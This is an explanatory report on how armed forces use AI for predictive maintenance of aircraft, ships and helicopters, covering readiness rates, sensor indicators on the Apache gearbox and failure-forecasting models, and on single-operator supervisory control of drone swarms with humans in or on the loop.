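# AI in military maintenance and in single-operator control of drone swarms

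## The two jobs and the terms they use

Armed forces are using artificial intelligence (AI) for two kinds of work that have long needed many trained people. In maintenance, software looks for signs that a part of an aircraft, ship or vehicle will soon fail. In drone operations, software steers a group of drones so that one person can direct all of them. In this report, drones are uncrewed vehicles that operate in the air, on land, or on or under water.

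Under the new approach, mechanics replace a part before it breaks, because a failure would ground the aircraft or, in flight, endanger the crew. In an early US Air Force version described by the trade outlet C4ISRNET (2019), software reads the sensors already on an aircraft, estimates how far a component has degraded, and alerts the mechanic once the wear passes a set limit.

For a drone operator, it begins with one order to a whole group. The operator might tell several craft to hold position, save their batteries and wait unless a threat crosses a named line. That is a sample order from Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* (2026), an article on a Pentagon contest for an orchestrator, software that turns one operator's orders into tasks for a mixed group of drones and reports back. (The Pentagon is the US Department of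 Defense, or DoD, which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025.)

### Readiness and three ways to maintain a weapon

The purpose of maintenance is readiness, which the Pentagon defines as the ability of forces to fight and meet the demands of their assigned missions. The definition appears in *Military Readiness* (2022), from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

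Readiness in that sense is hard to measure, so for aircraft people usually use the mission-capable rate instead, which is the share of time that a fleet's aircraft can perform at least one of their assigned missions. For example, a squadron of ten jets has 300 aircraft-days in a thirty-day month. If the jets could perform at least one of their missions on 180 of those, the rate is 60 per cent. A jet with a broken radar still counts if it can fly one of its missions without it. The stricter full mission-capable rate counts only the time when an aircraft can perform all of its assigned missions.

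GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) reports that the US mission-capable rate for the F-35 fighter, the Pentagon's most costly weapon, fell from 67 per cent in fiscal year 2021 to 44 per cent in 2025. The full mission-capable rate fell from 38 to 25 per cent. These rates cover only aircraft that units hold, so a jet away at a repair depot is left out rather than counted as unavailable. A fall in the rate does not necessarily mean that more parts are breaking. Air Force officials attributed the 2025 decline partly to scarce parts and work on corrosion, and partly to new jets that arrived unable to fly missions because their software was late, a problem that better forecasts of part failures would not have prevented.

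GAO explains the three kinds of maintenance with a tyre. Under reactive maintenance, the crew drives until the tyre bursts and then replaces it. A burst at speed can damage the suspension and injure people. If a weapon breaks down somewhere remote, the force may have to send parts and specialists to it. Under preventive maintenance, a mechanic changes the tyre every 30,000 miles or three years, whatever its condition. This is easy to plan and budget for, but it wastes good tyres and does not help when one wears out at 20,000 miles.

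Predictive maintenance uses condition monitoring or past records to repair or replace a part shortly before it would fail. For the tyre, mechanics combine sensor readings with what they know of earlier tyres to decide when to change it. In Pentagon policy, maintenance scheduled on evidence of need is called condition-based maintenance plus, or CBM+. The DoD Inspector General (2022), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, treats CBM+ as the overall strategy and predictive maintenance as one technique, while GAO uses "predictive maintenance" as the umbrella term for CBM+ and several other names.

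Most weapons get a mixture of maintenance types. It makes sense to run a cabin lamp until it fails, but not a helicopter's gearbox. According to Navy figures in GAO's 2022 report, maintenance on F/A-18 fighters in fiscal year 2021 was 40 per cent reactive, 39 per cent preventive and 21 per cent predictive. For the main class of destroyers, it was 55 per cent reactive and 45 per cent preventive, with no predictive work. These shares are probably rough, since Navy officials told the auditors they were still working on ways to report the three categories more accurately.

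Predictive maintenance does not always need AI or new sensors. GAO makes both points, though only in footnotes. The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center (AFLCMC), which supports the service's aircraft, distinguishes forecasts based on records of past failures from forecasts based on live sensor data. It now applies AI to both. But forecasting from records needs no sensors, and an analyst could do a simple version in a spreadsheet. For example, if a certain pump has usually failed at around 900 flying hours, the analyst could schedule its replacement at 800.

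### From piloting one drone to supervising many

In remote piloting, a person steers one drone from a distance, moment by moment. In supervisory control, software does that steering while a person sets goals and limits and steps in when needed. Engineers borrowed the term from management, and the comparison is fairly accurate. A manager assigns tasks, gets periodic reports, and changes the plan when the reports are bad. Likewise, an operator who moves from piloting to supervising spends less time on the controls and more on planning, monitoring, and diagnosing problems.

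A swarm is a group of drones that share information and adjust to one another. Many so-called swarms don't meet this definition. The standard example is the drone light show, in which the drones typically fly preprogrammed routes under central control (DroneDJ, 2026). If one drone is removed, a typical light show has a hole in its picture, whereas the remaining drones in a true swarm detect the loss and divide up the missing drone's work.

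Official definitions can be looser. GAO's *Drone Swarm Technologies* (2023) covers groups of three to thousands of drones that carry out a mission together with limited human attention. It counts preset flight paths among the methods of control, so a drone light show qualifies. In *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, Robert Tollast uses the term more narrowly. He prefers to call current technology "Single Operator, Multi-Platform" operation, and writes that swarms have appeared in live-fire trials but not on any meaningful scale on Ukraine's battlefields.

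Tollast's label is useful because it separates how many drones a person directs from whether the drones coordinate with each other. The word "swarm" conflates the two. An operator could supervise twenty drones that each fly their own route on autopilot and don't communicate with each other. This would require fewer pilots, just as a swarm would, but if one drone went down, the operator would have to notice and send another.

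A system has a human in the loop if it waits for a person's approval before acting, and a human on the loop if it acts unless a person stops it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that US policy bases this distinction for weapons on the operator's role in selecting and attacking targets, not on how sophisticated the machine is. A "fire and forget" missile is sophisticated but still has a human in the loop, because a person chooses the target before the missile guides itself there. The Phalanx gun on many warships can operate with a human on the loop. In automatic mode it detects, tracks and fires at incoming missiles by itself, but the crew can order it to hold fire.

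Applying the labels to a group of drones can be harder. In January 2026 the Pentagon released a video, less than a minute and a half long, of an experiment in which four drones attacked three simulated tanks. The narrator said that the lead drone would identify what to hit. Auterion, the company whose software coordinated the group, told Breaking Defense that a human operator had designated the targets. By the company's account, a human was in the loop, but the narrator's account leaves room for doubt.

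### Why armed forces want both

The case for predictive maintenance starts with a shortage of maintainers. The four US services had about 29,000 fewer uniformed maintainers in fiscal year 2021 than in 2007, according to Pentagon data in GAO's 2022 report, while their weapons grew older and the replacements more complicated. Of the 49 types of military aircraft that GAO reviewed for roughly the same period, four met their annual mission-capable goal in most years and 26 never met it.

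The government's own depots and yards, which do the heavier repairs, are also short of workers. *Pentagon Using AI to Address Weapon System Readiness Challenges* (Luckenbaugh, 2026) quotes Patrick Kelleher, the Pentagon official responsible for materiel readiness, as saying in May 2026, "We simply do not have a sufficient workforce." Kelleher thinks hiring alone would not fix the shortage quickly, because a welder fresh out of school is a poor substitute for one with forty years' experience.

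Mechanics spend too much of their limited time on guesswork. Roza (2026), in *How airmen working on C-130s are leading a ‘revolution’ in aircraft maintenance*, describes a habit airmen call "swaptronics", in which they replace the part most likely to be causing a fault and, if the fault remains, replace the next most likely. The parts often cost tens of thousands of dollars each. The C-130J transport aircraft is full of sensors that could have narrowed the search, but the Air Force did not buy access to the detailed data when it bought the aircraft because it believed such a modern aircraft could more or less diagnose itself. Mechanics instead got something closer to a car's "check engine" light. Aaron Cordroch, a retired master sergeant who helped build a system to read the fault data, described spending twelve hours on a fault and sometimes still not knowing the cause.

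Diagnosis of this kind identifies what is broken now and why. It is a different task from prediction, though the same data can serve both, and it may help overworked mechanics sooner. Prediction can add to their workload in the short run. Service officials told GAO's auditors that experienced maintainers would have to learn the new methods and teach them to others before the methods saved any time. The services have mostly not measured whether readiness has improved as a result.

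With drones, the shortage is of operators. Breaking Defense reported that the Pentagon's current model needs at least one trained person per drone for all but the most basic tasks. At that ratio, flying a thousand drones at once takes at least a thousand operators. A US Air Force entry in Stanford H4D's *2026 Problem Statements* (2026), a list of military problems for students to work on, calls this a "one-pilot, one-drone paradigm". It adds that commanders who supervise three or more drones face severe overload because the sensor feeds reach them on interfaces that do not connect. The entry is a pitch for a student project and gives no measurements, but it attributes the overload to the interfaces as much as to the number of drones, which suggests that better software might help.

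One-operator control would reduce the number of people needed by less than the ratio of drones to operators implies. According to RUSI's commentary, each drone operator is supported by drivers and specialists in communications, electronic warfare, engineering and bomb assembly. In an invented case where every drone needs one pilot and four supporters, ten drones need fifty people. If one operator can direct all ten and nothing else changes, they need forty-one. The total falls by less than a fifth, although the number of pilots falls by nine-tenths. The larger gain may be in training, if ordinary soldiers can give the orders without a pilot's skills.

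### Machines watch, people handle the exceptions

A mechanic responding to an alert and an operator supervising twenty drones are in a similar position. Software monitors the equipment continuously, and the person deals only with what it flags as abnormal. The Navy now reads certain shipboard sensors once a second instead of once an hour, which is too often for a sailor to keep up with. An autopilot likewise corrects a drone's course far more often than a person supervising twenty drones could.

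The software can misclassify things in two ways. A false alarm is a warning about something sound or harmless, which can lead a mechanic to remove a good gearbox or an operator to turn away from nineteen drones to look at a fishing boat. A miss is a real problem that triggers no warning, such as a gearbox that then fails in flight or a boat that turns out to be hostile. Software that warns more readily misses fewer problems but raises more false alarms. Any claim about accuracy therefore needs a figure for each kind of error, and often there is only one. An airline told GAO's auditors that more than 95 per cent of its maintenance prompts are valid. That figure suggests few false alarms, but it does not show how many parts failed without a prompt.

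Sensors on an Army Apache helicopter detected a fault in a nose gearbox that might have failed within a few hours, and the Army's aviation commander told GAO that catching it may have saved two lives. But people stop acting on warnings when they prove wrong. In the Navy's first trial of predictive maintenance aboard a ship, the crew took no action on the prompts, partly because some of the algorithms were incorrect. After the Navy corrected the algorithms and coached the crew, the sailors acted on more of the prompts.

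The number of warnings matters as well as their quality. If each of twenty drones needs a decision once every ten minutes, the operator faces a new one every thirty seconds, even if every request is justified. Maintainers and operators also have to understand each warning or request. Officials from all four services told GAO that busy maintainers hesitate to work on something that "is not broken yet", or to change a routine without knowing why. In the Defense Innovation Unit's contest announcement (DIU, 2026), Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directs the Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, likewise said that the human should always have a clear understanding of what the system is doing and why.

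The two jobs differ in three ways. Nobody deliberately conceals the wear on a bearing, whereas an enemy will jam radio links and send decoys. A mechanic can often take hours over an alert, while a drone operator may have only seconds. If no mechanic reads an alert, the aircraft keeps flying with the worn part until someone acts or the part breaks, but a drone with a human on the loop goes ahead with its planned action if the operator doesn't respond.

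## Choosing which parts to monitor and gathering the data

Most parts of an aircraft or ship aren't worth fitting with a sensor. To find the ones that are, engineers list each part's failure modes (the ways it can fail) and ask how serious each one would be, whether it gives a measurable warning, and whether the warning comes early enough to act on. The answers can differ within a single part. A gearbox that leaks grease may run for weeks before it breaks, but a gear tooth with a flaw deep in the metal may snap with little warning. Some serious failures, such as a chip burning out in a flight computer, give no warning at all. In that case, a second computer is better protection than a sensor.

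Under Pentagon guidance, the services are supposed to choose what to monitor through a business-case analysis. GAO found in 2022 that they had relied on pilot projects and local initiative instead. The Air Force did look for the parts that degrade its fleets most, which is close to the textbook method, but it concentrated on the B-1 bomber and the KC-135 tanker partly because the people responsible for maintaining them pushed for it. The Navy picked its main class of destroyers because their historical records were more reliable, and began with the USS Mason because sensors could be installed during a planned overhaul. The Marine Corps chose a new light truck partly because it came with diagnostics built in. These are sensible places to learn, but success on the ships with the best records is weak evidence that monitoring will work on other ships.

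Danger to the crew mattered more in the Navy's choice of the F/A-18 fighter. Pilots of the F/A-18 and related aircraft were suffering "physiological episodes", in which a lack of oxygen, a loss of cabin pressure or something similar impairs the pilot. The number of episodes rose from 13 in fiscal year 2010 to 165 in 2017, and the Navy sped up its monitoring work partly in response.

### The warning interval

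The time between the first detectable sign of a fault and the failure itself determines how often a part must be inspected. Engineers at the University of South Carolina measured this time for a leaking seal on the tail rotor gearbox of the Apache attack helicopter. *CBM Component Testing at the University of South Carolina* (Goodman, Bayoumi and colleagues, 2009) describes how the team deliberately gave three gearboxes the fault and ran them until they failed, after 490, 487 and 573 hours. The tests also corrected the list of failure modes. Grease moved freely from the main gear compartment into the neighbouring mast, which engineers had thought impossible, and the leak eventually starved the gear teeth of lubricant.

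The Army gives these helicopters scheduled maintenance every 250 flying hours. In the worst case, a leak starts just after an inspection. The next inspection comes 250 hours later, when the shortest-lived gearbox would have 237 hours left, so it would fail before the following inspection at 500 hours. The schedule therefore guarantees inspectors only one chance to catch the leak, and if they overlook one leak in ten, they have a 10% chance of missing it before the gearbox fails.

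A planner who wants more certainty can use a simple rule:

longest gap between inspections = (warning interval − time needed to act) ÷ number of chances wanted

With a warning interval of 487 hours, 50 hours to obtain a new gearbox and two chances to spot the leak, the gap between checks comes to about 218 hours. Three gearboxes are a small sample, so a cautious planner would check more often. The 487 hours run from the start of the leak, so a vibration sensor that registers nothing until the teeth are short of grease would give less warning.

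When faults give less notice than the time between inspections, many lead to failure before anyone detects them. A Boeing manager quoted in Mönch's *From Routine Maintenance to Predictive Digital Solutions* claims that some of the company's helicopter warnings give more than 100 flying hours' notice. If a fault gives exactly 100 hours' notice, an inspection every 250 hours will fall within that period only 40 per cent of the time. The main argument for putting a sensor on the aircraft is that it removes this problem by taking a reading on every flight.

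### What each signal can reveal

| Signal | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Vibration | Damaged gears and bearings, unbalanced shafts | Harmless oddities can look like damage |
| Oil debris | Metal that gears and bearings shed as they wear | May not identify which part is shedding it |
| Temperature | Friction, poor lubrication, blocked cooling | Often rises only near the end of a part's life |
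| Pressure | Leaks, clogged filters, weak pumps | Changes with load and altitude as well as faults |
| Electrical current | Straining motors, short circuits | Some faults vanish when a mechanic tests for them |
| Fault codes | Readings that a system's own computer rejects | Cover only faults that designers anticipated |
| Repair records | Parts that fail early or at a typical age | Depend on what mechanics write down |

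Several monitoring efforts have caught faults that people missed. GAO describes a B-1 bomber with a short circuit that mechanics could not find. A contractor located the wire by analyzing the aircraft's data, which may have saved the mechanics hundreds of hours of searching. On a Marine Corps truck, condition monitoring found a fault serious enough to warrant a dashboard warning light, but the light had not come on. Crews of the H-1 helicopter have replaced cracked and contaminated bearings before they failed, and the Navy estimates that this avoided 29 emergency landings.

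Vibration monitoring suits helicopters because each rotating part turns at its own rate. An Army manual, *TM 1-6625-724-13&P*, lists the rates for the Apache. At normal speed on the older A model, the main rotor turns 4.8 times a second, the shaft in the nose gearbox 164 times and the hydraulic pump about 211 times. A new vibration at 164 cycles a second therefore probably comes from the nose gearbox.

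### The Apache nose gearbox

The Apache has two nose gearboxes, each passing power from one engine towards the main transmission. The near-failure that GAO reported came from the first unit to put health sensors on the helicopter. Major General Todd Royar commanded that unit in 2005 and later ran the Army's Aviation and Missile Command. According to Gordon (2021), in *AMCOM commander outlines vision for predictive maintenance to industry partners*, Royar told an industry audience that the unit took the flagged gearbox apart and found it close to failure.

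In *Evaluation of Gear Condition Indicator Performance on Rotorcraft Fleet*, Army and NASA engineers Antolick, Branning and colleagues explain how the Apache's system produces its readings. A sensor measures vibration, and a processor on the helicopter averages the signal over many turns of one shaft, so that vibration from parts turning at other rates largely cancels out. The processor then separates the remaining signal into frequencies.

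Healthy gears produce a strong tone at the rate their teeth meet, which is the shaft's speed multiplied by the number of teeth on its gear. A 30-tooth gear on a shaft that turns 100 times a second gives a tone at 3,000 cycles a second. A damaged tooth disturbs this tone once per turn, which adds weaker tones on either side, at 2,900 and 3,100. The sideband index is the average strength of those two side tones. If an index like this passes a set limit, the system alerts the maintainers, who decide whether to remove the gearbox. If they do, taking it apart shows whether it was damaged.

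That last step is useful even when the alert was correct. *Condition monitoring and failure analysis* (Symonds, 2005) describes a Chinook transport helicopter whose vibration data pointed to a bad bearing. Explaining the damage required a laboratory examination, in which metallurgists found a fracture beneath the surface of one roller.

The Apache story is good evidence that monitoring can catch a dangerous fault, but it doesn't show how often that happens. GAO's version seems to come from the same officer, and nobody ran the gearbox to failure to see how many hours it had left. A broader check comes from Antolick and colleagues, who collected data on twelve Apache nose gearboxes that engineers had opened and found damaged, and calculated what the competing indicators would have shown.

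The Army's main gear indicator at the time, FM4, responded to only two of the eleven gearboxes with enough data. FM4 removes the tones that a gear should make and measures how spiky the remaining signal is. A healthy gear scores about 3, and the alarm threshold is somewhere between 5 and 7. One broken tooth produces a sharp spike, so the indicator had worked well on test rigs where researchers damaged a single tooth. In the fleet, the usual damage was pitting and wear. As damage spreads around a gear, the spikes blend into the general noise and the score falls again.

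FM4 also raised many false alarms, often because it had detected a real peculiarity in how the gear teeth met that engineers judged harmless. The sideband index responded to eleven of the twelve gearboxes and to both sets of test-rig data, a detection rate of 93 per cent. But that figure covers only damaged gears, so it doesn't show how often the index would flag a sound one.

*Continued Evaluation of Gear Condition Indicator Performance on Rotorcraft Fleet* (Delgado, Dempsey and colleagues, 2013) uses a different test. An indicator that tracks damage should drop when mechanics replace the damaged gear. On one helicopter, the average sideband index for the input gear fell from 4.3 to 0.75 after the replacement. The index fell clearly in eight of ten cases for the input gear and six of ten for the output gear, while FM4 fell clearly in only one of ten for each. The sideband index is still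 much the better indicator, though these results are less impressive than the 93 per cent figure suggests.

Monitoring works best on failure modes that engineers already know about. By 2022 the Army had put monitoring equipment on all its Apaches. In April 2026 an Army safety document warned that some main transmissions on the newest model could fail internally, possibly causing a loss of tail rotor thrust, electrical power and hydraulics. Defense One's *Army probes Apache transmission problem as service rushes to ditch older helicopters* (2026) reported that the cause was unknown and that the Army had grounded the affected transmissions. It is not publicly known whether the sensors gave any warning. After a fatal Apache crash in Texas that August, a US official ruled out the transmission as a cause, but Boeing was still working with the Army on the defect, according to Defense One's *Army’s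 Apache grounding prompted by deadly Texas crash will end this week* (2026).

Engineers can add an unfamiliar fault to the list of those they monitor once someone has caught it. Roosevelt reported in Defense Daily that the monitoring system on an Apache detected damage to a bearing in the tail rotor assembly before the bearing failed. The Army's team and its supplier used stored raw data from such faults to build an indicator for that problem, which they installed on other Apaches. The account comes from the supplier, but the method is sound, though it works only if someone has kept the raw data.

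### From the vehicle to the analyst

Readings typically go from a sensor to a recorder on the vehicle, then by memory card, portable computer or radio to a database, where analysts compare them with repair records and send a prompt to the mechanics. Basic equipment can limit this process. Army officials told GAO that they had too few portable computers to collect the data, and that obsolete memory cards may limit how much the sensors on some aircraft can record.

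Ships have a harder problem because everything they send ashore must share limited bandwidth. The Navy's move from hourly to per-second readings raises one sensor's output from 24 readings a day to 86,400. Computers aboard can analyse the readings and send only a summary, but if the ship then deletes the originals, analysts lose the kind of raw data that helped the Apache team with its tail rotor bearing.

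Repair records can also cause problems, because analysts need them to check whether a warning was right. Delgado and colleagues had to discard half of their twenty sets of gearbox data because the sets had too few readings or no photographs of the dismantled gears. The remaining reports described similar damage in inconsistent terms. The helicopter's own system also cannot detect when mechanics have swapped a gearbox. One of the indicators that Antolick and colleagues tested needs thirty earlier readings for comparison, so after an unrecorded swap it would compare the new gearbox with readings from the old one.

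Miscoded entries can be worse than missing ones because they look like good data. Suppose mechanics remove ten pumps at around 900 hours, six because they failed and four because they were in the way of another repair. If the records list all ten as failures, the pump will seem less durable than it is, and the service will replace healthy pumps early. To fix this, Royar proposes tracking each component by serial number, instead of managing all parts of a type together, and agreeing on one data standard for every helicopter.

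Even accurate records may be in databases that don't connect. In 2022 the Marine Corps began cataloguing the repair parts and consumable items for its F-35 fighters. Colonel Robert Petersen, who heads its aviation sustainment branch, told DefenseScoop for its article *Marine Corps prototyping AI tools for aviation supply, predictive maintenance* that the existing data was "siloed" and unavailable in any useful form. The Marines started with the F-35 because they compete with allies for its parts in a global supply chain.

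By the spring of 2026 they had logged every consumable and used prototype tools to compile two trial packages of parts. They had also begun extracting data on the KC-130J tanker. A tool to predict failures was due to reach a unit at Yuma, Arizona, that summer, about four years after the cataloguing began. A list of parts does not show how each one fails. Ruggles and Carlson describe the Marines' AI plan in *Forging Decision Dominance with an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Warfighting Teammate*. Its first phase consists entirely of finding, accessing and cleaning data from scattered systems, and prediction comes in the second.

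Buying one large system does not necessarily solve the problem. Gebhardt (2026) reports in *Toward an AI-Powered Logistics Grid for Maintenance, Repair, and Overhaul* that the Pentagon has awarded Lockheed Martin $2.4 billion since fiscal year 2010 to sustain and modernise ALIS, the F-35's logistics software. Maintainers still had to do by hand some tasks it should have automated, and its data was poor enough that the Pentagon decided to rebuild the system. Gebhardt argues that the deeper problem is who holds the technical data, meaning the drawings, specifications and repair instructions for each part.

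An armed force can own an aircraft without owning that information. The Air Force's C-130J crews, for example, lacked access to detailed sensor data. Design data matters too, because an analyst who doesn't know how many teeth a gear has cannot work out at what frequency its tone should appear. A correct warning is also less useful if only one company can supply or repair the part. The Navy could neither repair the F/A-18's generator converter units nor find a second source for them, because the contractor would not share the data and did not answer a request for a price for the data. Contractors have a legitimate interest in protecting designs they paid to develop, so governments get the best terms by negotiating for access before they buy the weapon.

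Gebhardt finds that the less access the government has to a weapon's technical data, the less often the weapon tends to be available. This is weak evidence that limited access causes lower availability, because complicated weapons break more and contain more proprietary parts. Gebhardt also works for Govini, which sells software to the Pentagon for this kind of analysis. The individual cases, which come from the Pentagon's Inspector General, are more persuasive than the correlation.

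### Which drones are worth monitoring

GAO left uncrewed systems out of its 2022 review, but the same selection questions apply to them. Sensors are usually not worth adding to small expendable drones. Suppose a one-way drone costs $2,000, and one in fifty fails in flight from a fault that a sensor could have caught. Catching every such fault would save $40 per drone, so a $100 sensor would not be worth adding unless avoiding failed missions was valuable enough to make up the difference. It makes more sense to test each drone before launch and keep records by production batch, so that if several motors from one batch fail, the unit knows to set aside the rest.

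Large uncrewed ships are at the other extreme, because they may spend weeks at sea with nobody aboard to smell burning oil or tighten a loose fitting. In the 2021 defence act, Congress required engines for the Navy's planned large uncrewed ship to run for 720 hours, or thirty days, before the programme could enter formal development. NAVSEA, the command that builds and maintains the Navy's ships, describes the test rules in *U.S. Navy Achieves Significant Engine Testing Milestones* (2024). Nobody could touch the equipment during the run, even for routine maintenance, and an engine passed only if it showed no problem that would have needed attention on a thirty-day voyage.

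Six industry teams passed, the first in December 2023. Their engines came from Caterpillar, Cummins and MTU, a Rolls-Royce brand. NAVSEA's *U.S. Navy Completes Final Testing Milestone for Unmanned Surface Vessel Program* (2024) places the last test in Utah between 19 June and 5 September 2024. That period is more than twice as long as the run required, and the announcement doesn't explain the extra weeks. Neither announcement mentions failed attempts, so a pass rate can't be calculated from the six passes.

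Passing a single 720-hour test is also limited evidence of reliability. If failures occur at random, an engine that averages one every 720 hours would still pass 37 per cent of the time. For 95 per cent of thirty-day voyages to finish without an engine failure, the engine would have to average about 14,000 hours between failures. Long service can provide further evidence. Naval Today's *US Navy certifies Rolls-Royce mtu engines for autonomous vessels* (2026) reported in September that the larger of two MTU engine series had earned certification through two 720-hour tests, and the smaller through component tests and thousands of hours in the field. Engines of the smaller series drive Sea Hunter, an uncrewed ship that has logged tens of thousands of hours since 2016. The engines presumably received maintenance in port during that time, so this record is better evidence of durability than of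 the ability to run for a month without repairs.

The requirement has outlasted the original programme. The Navy merged its large and medium uncrewed ships into one programme in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Large Unmanned Surface Vessels (USVs)*. Defense-Aerospace's *Congress Wants Navy Drone Ships Built With No Crew Option* reported that a draft of the 2026 defence act would have made a 720-hour demonstration without repairs a condition of construction contracts. The same article says that sensors have fouled, fuel systems have malfunctioned and software has needed attention on the Navy's prototypes. An engine on a stand in Utah doesn't face all of these problems. Manufacturers are aiming for longer runs, and The Maritime Executive's *Everllence’s 175D Engine Capable of 1,500 Hours of Unmanned Operation* (2026) reports one company's claim that its engine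 can run unattended for about two months.

Designers can also plan for parts to fail. The Defiant, a prototype ship designed to carry no people, is due to test a power system made of four separate 200-kilowatt units. Marine Technology News' *Hyliion USX-1 Defiant USV Chosen as Launch Platform* (2026) presents this design as a way to cope without servicing at sea. If each unit had a one-in-ten chance of failing on a voyage, and the failures were independent, all four would fail on about one voyage in 10,000. But contaminated fuel could stop all four at once, so a sensor on the fuel supply may be more useful than one on any single unit.

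On a ship like this, a warning has to come early enough for the ship to reach someone who can make the repair. If port is five days away, a warning 100 hours before the failure comes 20 hours too late, unless the ship can slow down or switch to another engine. Seawater also blocks most radio signals, so an undersea drone may be unable to report a fault until it surfaces.

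## Forecasting when a part will fail

A failure forecast can estimate a part's remaining useful life, which is the operating time left before it fails or passes a set limit. It can also give the probability of failure within a set period, such as a 4 per cent chance in the next 50 flight hours. Probabilities usually help a planner more, because a remaining life of "300 hours" doesn't show whether the likely range is 280 to 320 hours or 50 to 900.

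Methods for forecasting when a part will fail range from a single alarm limit to large neural networks. The more complex methods need more data and are not always more accurate.

### Thresholds and anomaly detection

The simplest method is a fixed threshold, like the limits on the Apache's gear indicators. It needs one trustworthy signal and an engineer who knows what level is dangerous. A threshold gives no date on its own, but an analyst can get one by extending the trend:

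remaining life = (current reading − limit) ÷ rate of decline

If a reading is 16, falls by 1 every 1,000 hours and has a lower limit of 12, the part has about 4,000 hours left.

Few real signals decline steadily. In *Towards Real-World RUL Prediction for Aircraft Compressors Under Variable Conditions*, Zhang, Prakash and Tang (2026) studied the compressors that supply air to airliner cabins. The best sign of wear was the surge margin, which measures how far a compressor is from the point where its airflow becomes unstable. The margin shrinks over thousands of hours as the blades erode. It also shrinks by about as much during every climb as it does over the compressor's whole life, then recovers during the descent. A fixed limit could therefore cause false alarms during climbs and missed wear during descents. To correct for this, the researchers used only high-speed readings, averaged them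 over many flights, and compared each compressor with its own starting level.

Anomaly detection software models normal behaviour from healthy flights and flags departures from it, so an engineer doesn't need to set a limit. Suppose an engine's oil temperature in cruise averages 80 degrees, with a standard deviation of 4. If the readings follow a bell curve, a temperature of 92 degrees or more should occur about once in 740 cruises, so it is worth investigating.

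Anomaly detection is attractive because it needs no examples of failure, which are scarce. But an unusual reading may only reflect a hot day, a new route or a replacement sensor. The method also doesn't estimate how long a part has left before it fails.

### Survival models

A survival model estimates risk from the ages at which similar parts failed. Engineers often use the Weibull formula:

R(t) = exp(−(t/η)^β)

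R(t) is the share of parts still working after t hours. The scale, η (eta), is the age by which about 63 per cent of parts have failed. The shape, β (beta), describes how the risk of failure changes with age. If β is below 1, the risk falls with age, as it does when manufacturing defects cause early failures. If β is 1, an old part is no more likely to fail than a new one, and replacing it on schedule achieves nothing. If β is above 1, the risk rises with age because the part wears out.

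Take a part with β = 3 and η = 2,000 flight hours. The share of such parts that reach 1,500 hours is exp(−0.75³), or 65.6 per cent. The share that reach 1,550 hours is exp(−0.775³), or 62.8 per cent. A part now at 1,500 hours has already survived that long, so its chance of failing in the next 50 hours is:

1 − R(1,550)/R(1,500) = 1 − 0.628/0.656 ≈ 4.3 per cent

A new part of the same type has about a 0.002 per cent chance of failing in its first 50 hours, so replacing the old one removes nearly all the near-term risk. With β = 1 and the same η, the old and new parts would each have a 2.5 per cent chance of failing in the next 50 hours.

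This method needs only the ages at which parts failed or came off the aircraft, so it works for parts that have no sensors. Its weakness is that it treats all parts of the same age alike. A gearbox that has spent 1,500 hours hauling heavy loads through dust gets the same 4.3 per cent as one that has spent those hours in lighter use and cleaner air.

### How a sensor reading changes the estimate

A sensor can help to tell those two gearboxes apart. Suppose a vibration alert sounds for 80 per cent of parts that will fail within 50 hours, and for 5 per cent of parts that won't. Among 10,000 parts at 1,500 hours, about 427 will fail within the next 50, and the alert sounds for 342 of them. It also sounds for 479 of the other 9,573. Of the 821 parts with an alert, 342 are about to fail, so an alert raises the estimated chance of failure within 50 hours from 4.3 to about 42 per cent. Without an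 alert, the estimate drops to about 0.9 per cent.

The chance of failure depends as much on the starting estimate as on the alert. If the same alert sounds on a new part, the chance of failure in the next 50 hours is still only about 0.02 per cent, and a sensor fault is a more likely cause of the alert than a gearbox fault.

Some survival models use readings directly. A proportional-hazards model multiplies a part's failure rate by a factor that depends on its readings. If past records link a certain vibration level to five times the usual rate, the 4.3 per cent becomes about 20 per cent.

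### Physics-based models

Another approach is to calculate how the damage grows. For a crack in metal, engineers often use Paris's law:

da/dN = C(ΔK)^m

Here a is the length of the crack, N is the number of times the part has been loaded, and ΔK measures how much the stress at the crack's tip varies with each load. Engineers find C and m for each material in the laboratory. If m is 3, a 10 per cent increase in stress makes the crack grow 33 per cent faster, which shortens the part's remaining life by about a quarter.

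A physics-based model can therefore produce a forecast for a mission that nobody has flown yet, which records alone can't do. It needs the material's properties, a history of the loads and a good estimate of the existing damage. It also covers only the mechanisms that engineers put into it. For example, grease leaked through the Apache tail gearbox by a route that engineers had thought impossible, so a model built on their earlier understanding would have left that failure out.

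### Neural networks

A neural network is a large adjustable formula. It might calculate a part's remaining life from the readings of 20 sensors over the last 30 flights. During training, software compares the formula's estimates with the true remaining life of parts whose whole history is on record, adjusts the formula slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many thousands of times.

Neural networks can detect combinations of small changes that no engineer specified. But they generally need many complete histories, and their estimates are hard to explain. An ordinary network also gives a precise-looking estimate even for an engine unlike any in its training data.

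Foundation models for time series are meant to reduce the need for data. Developers train them on large collections of measurements from many fields, and an engineer then adapts one to a particular machine with far fewer examples. Researchers have also tried general-purpose language models. In *Time-Series Retrieval for Grounding Multimodal Language Models in Remaining Useful Life Prediction*, Dimidov and Frank (2026) found that these models made smaller errors when given similar past cases alongside the new readings. The more capable models gained more from this, but Dimidov and Frank still see clear limits to using language models for this task in practice.

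### Few failures and early removals

Armed forces work hard to prevent failures, so they have little failure data to learn from. The consulting firm LMI tested a wide range of machine-learning techniques on military parts data and found that sparse records limited nearly all of them (*Forecasting Parts Demand Using Service Data and Machine Learning*, 2020).

Most existing records end before the part fails, because a mechanic replaces it on schedule or the study ends while it is still working. Statisticians call this censoring. The analyst knows, for example, that a part lasted at least 1,000 hours, but not how much longer it would have lasted. One public data set covers an unnamed component in more than 33,000 Scania trucks. *Deep End-to-End Survival Analysis with Temporal Consistency* (2024) uses a sample of 5,000 of those trucks, of which only 475 had the component repaired and the other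 90.5 per cent are censored.

Mishandling these records can badly distort a forecast. Suppose a force fits 100 of the parts from the Weibull example, whose true average life is nearly 1,800 hours, and replaces every survivor at 1,000 hours. About 12 will fail first, at an average age of roughly 740 hours. An analyst who discards the other 88 will conclude that the part lasts 740 hours, and one who counts all 100 removals as failures will get about 970.

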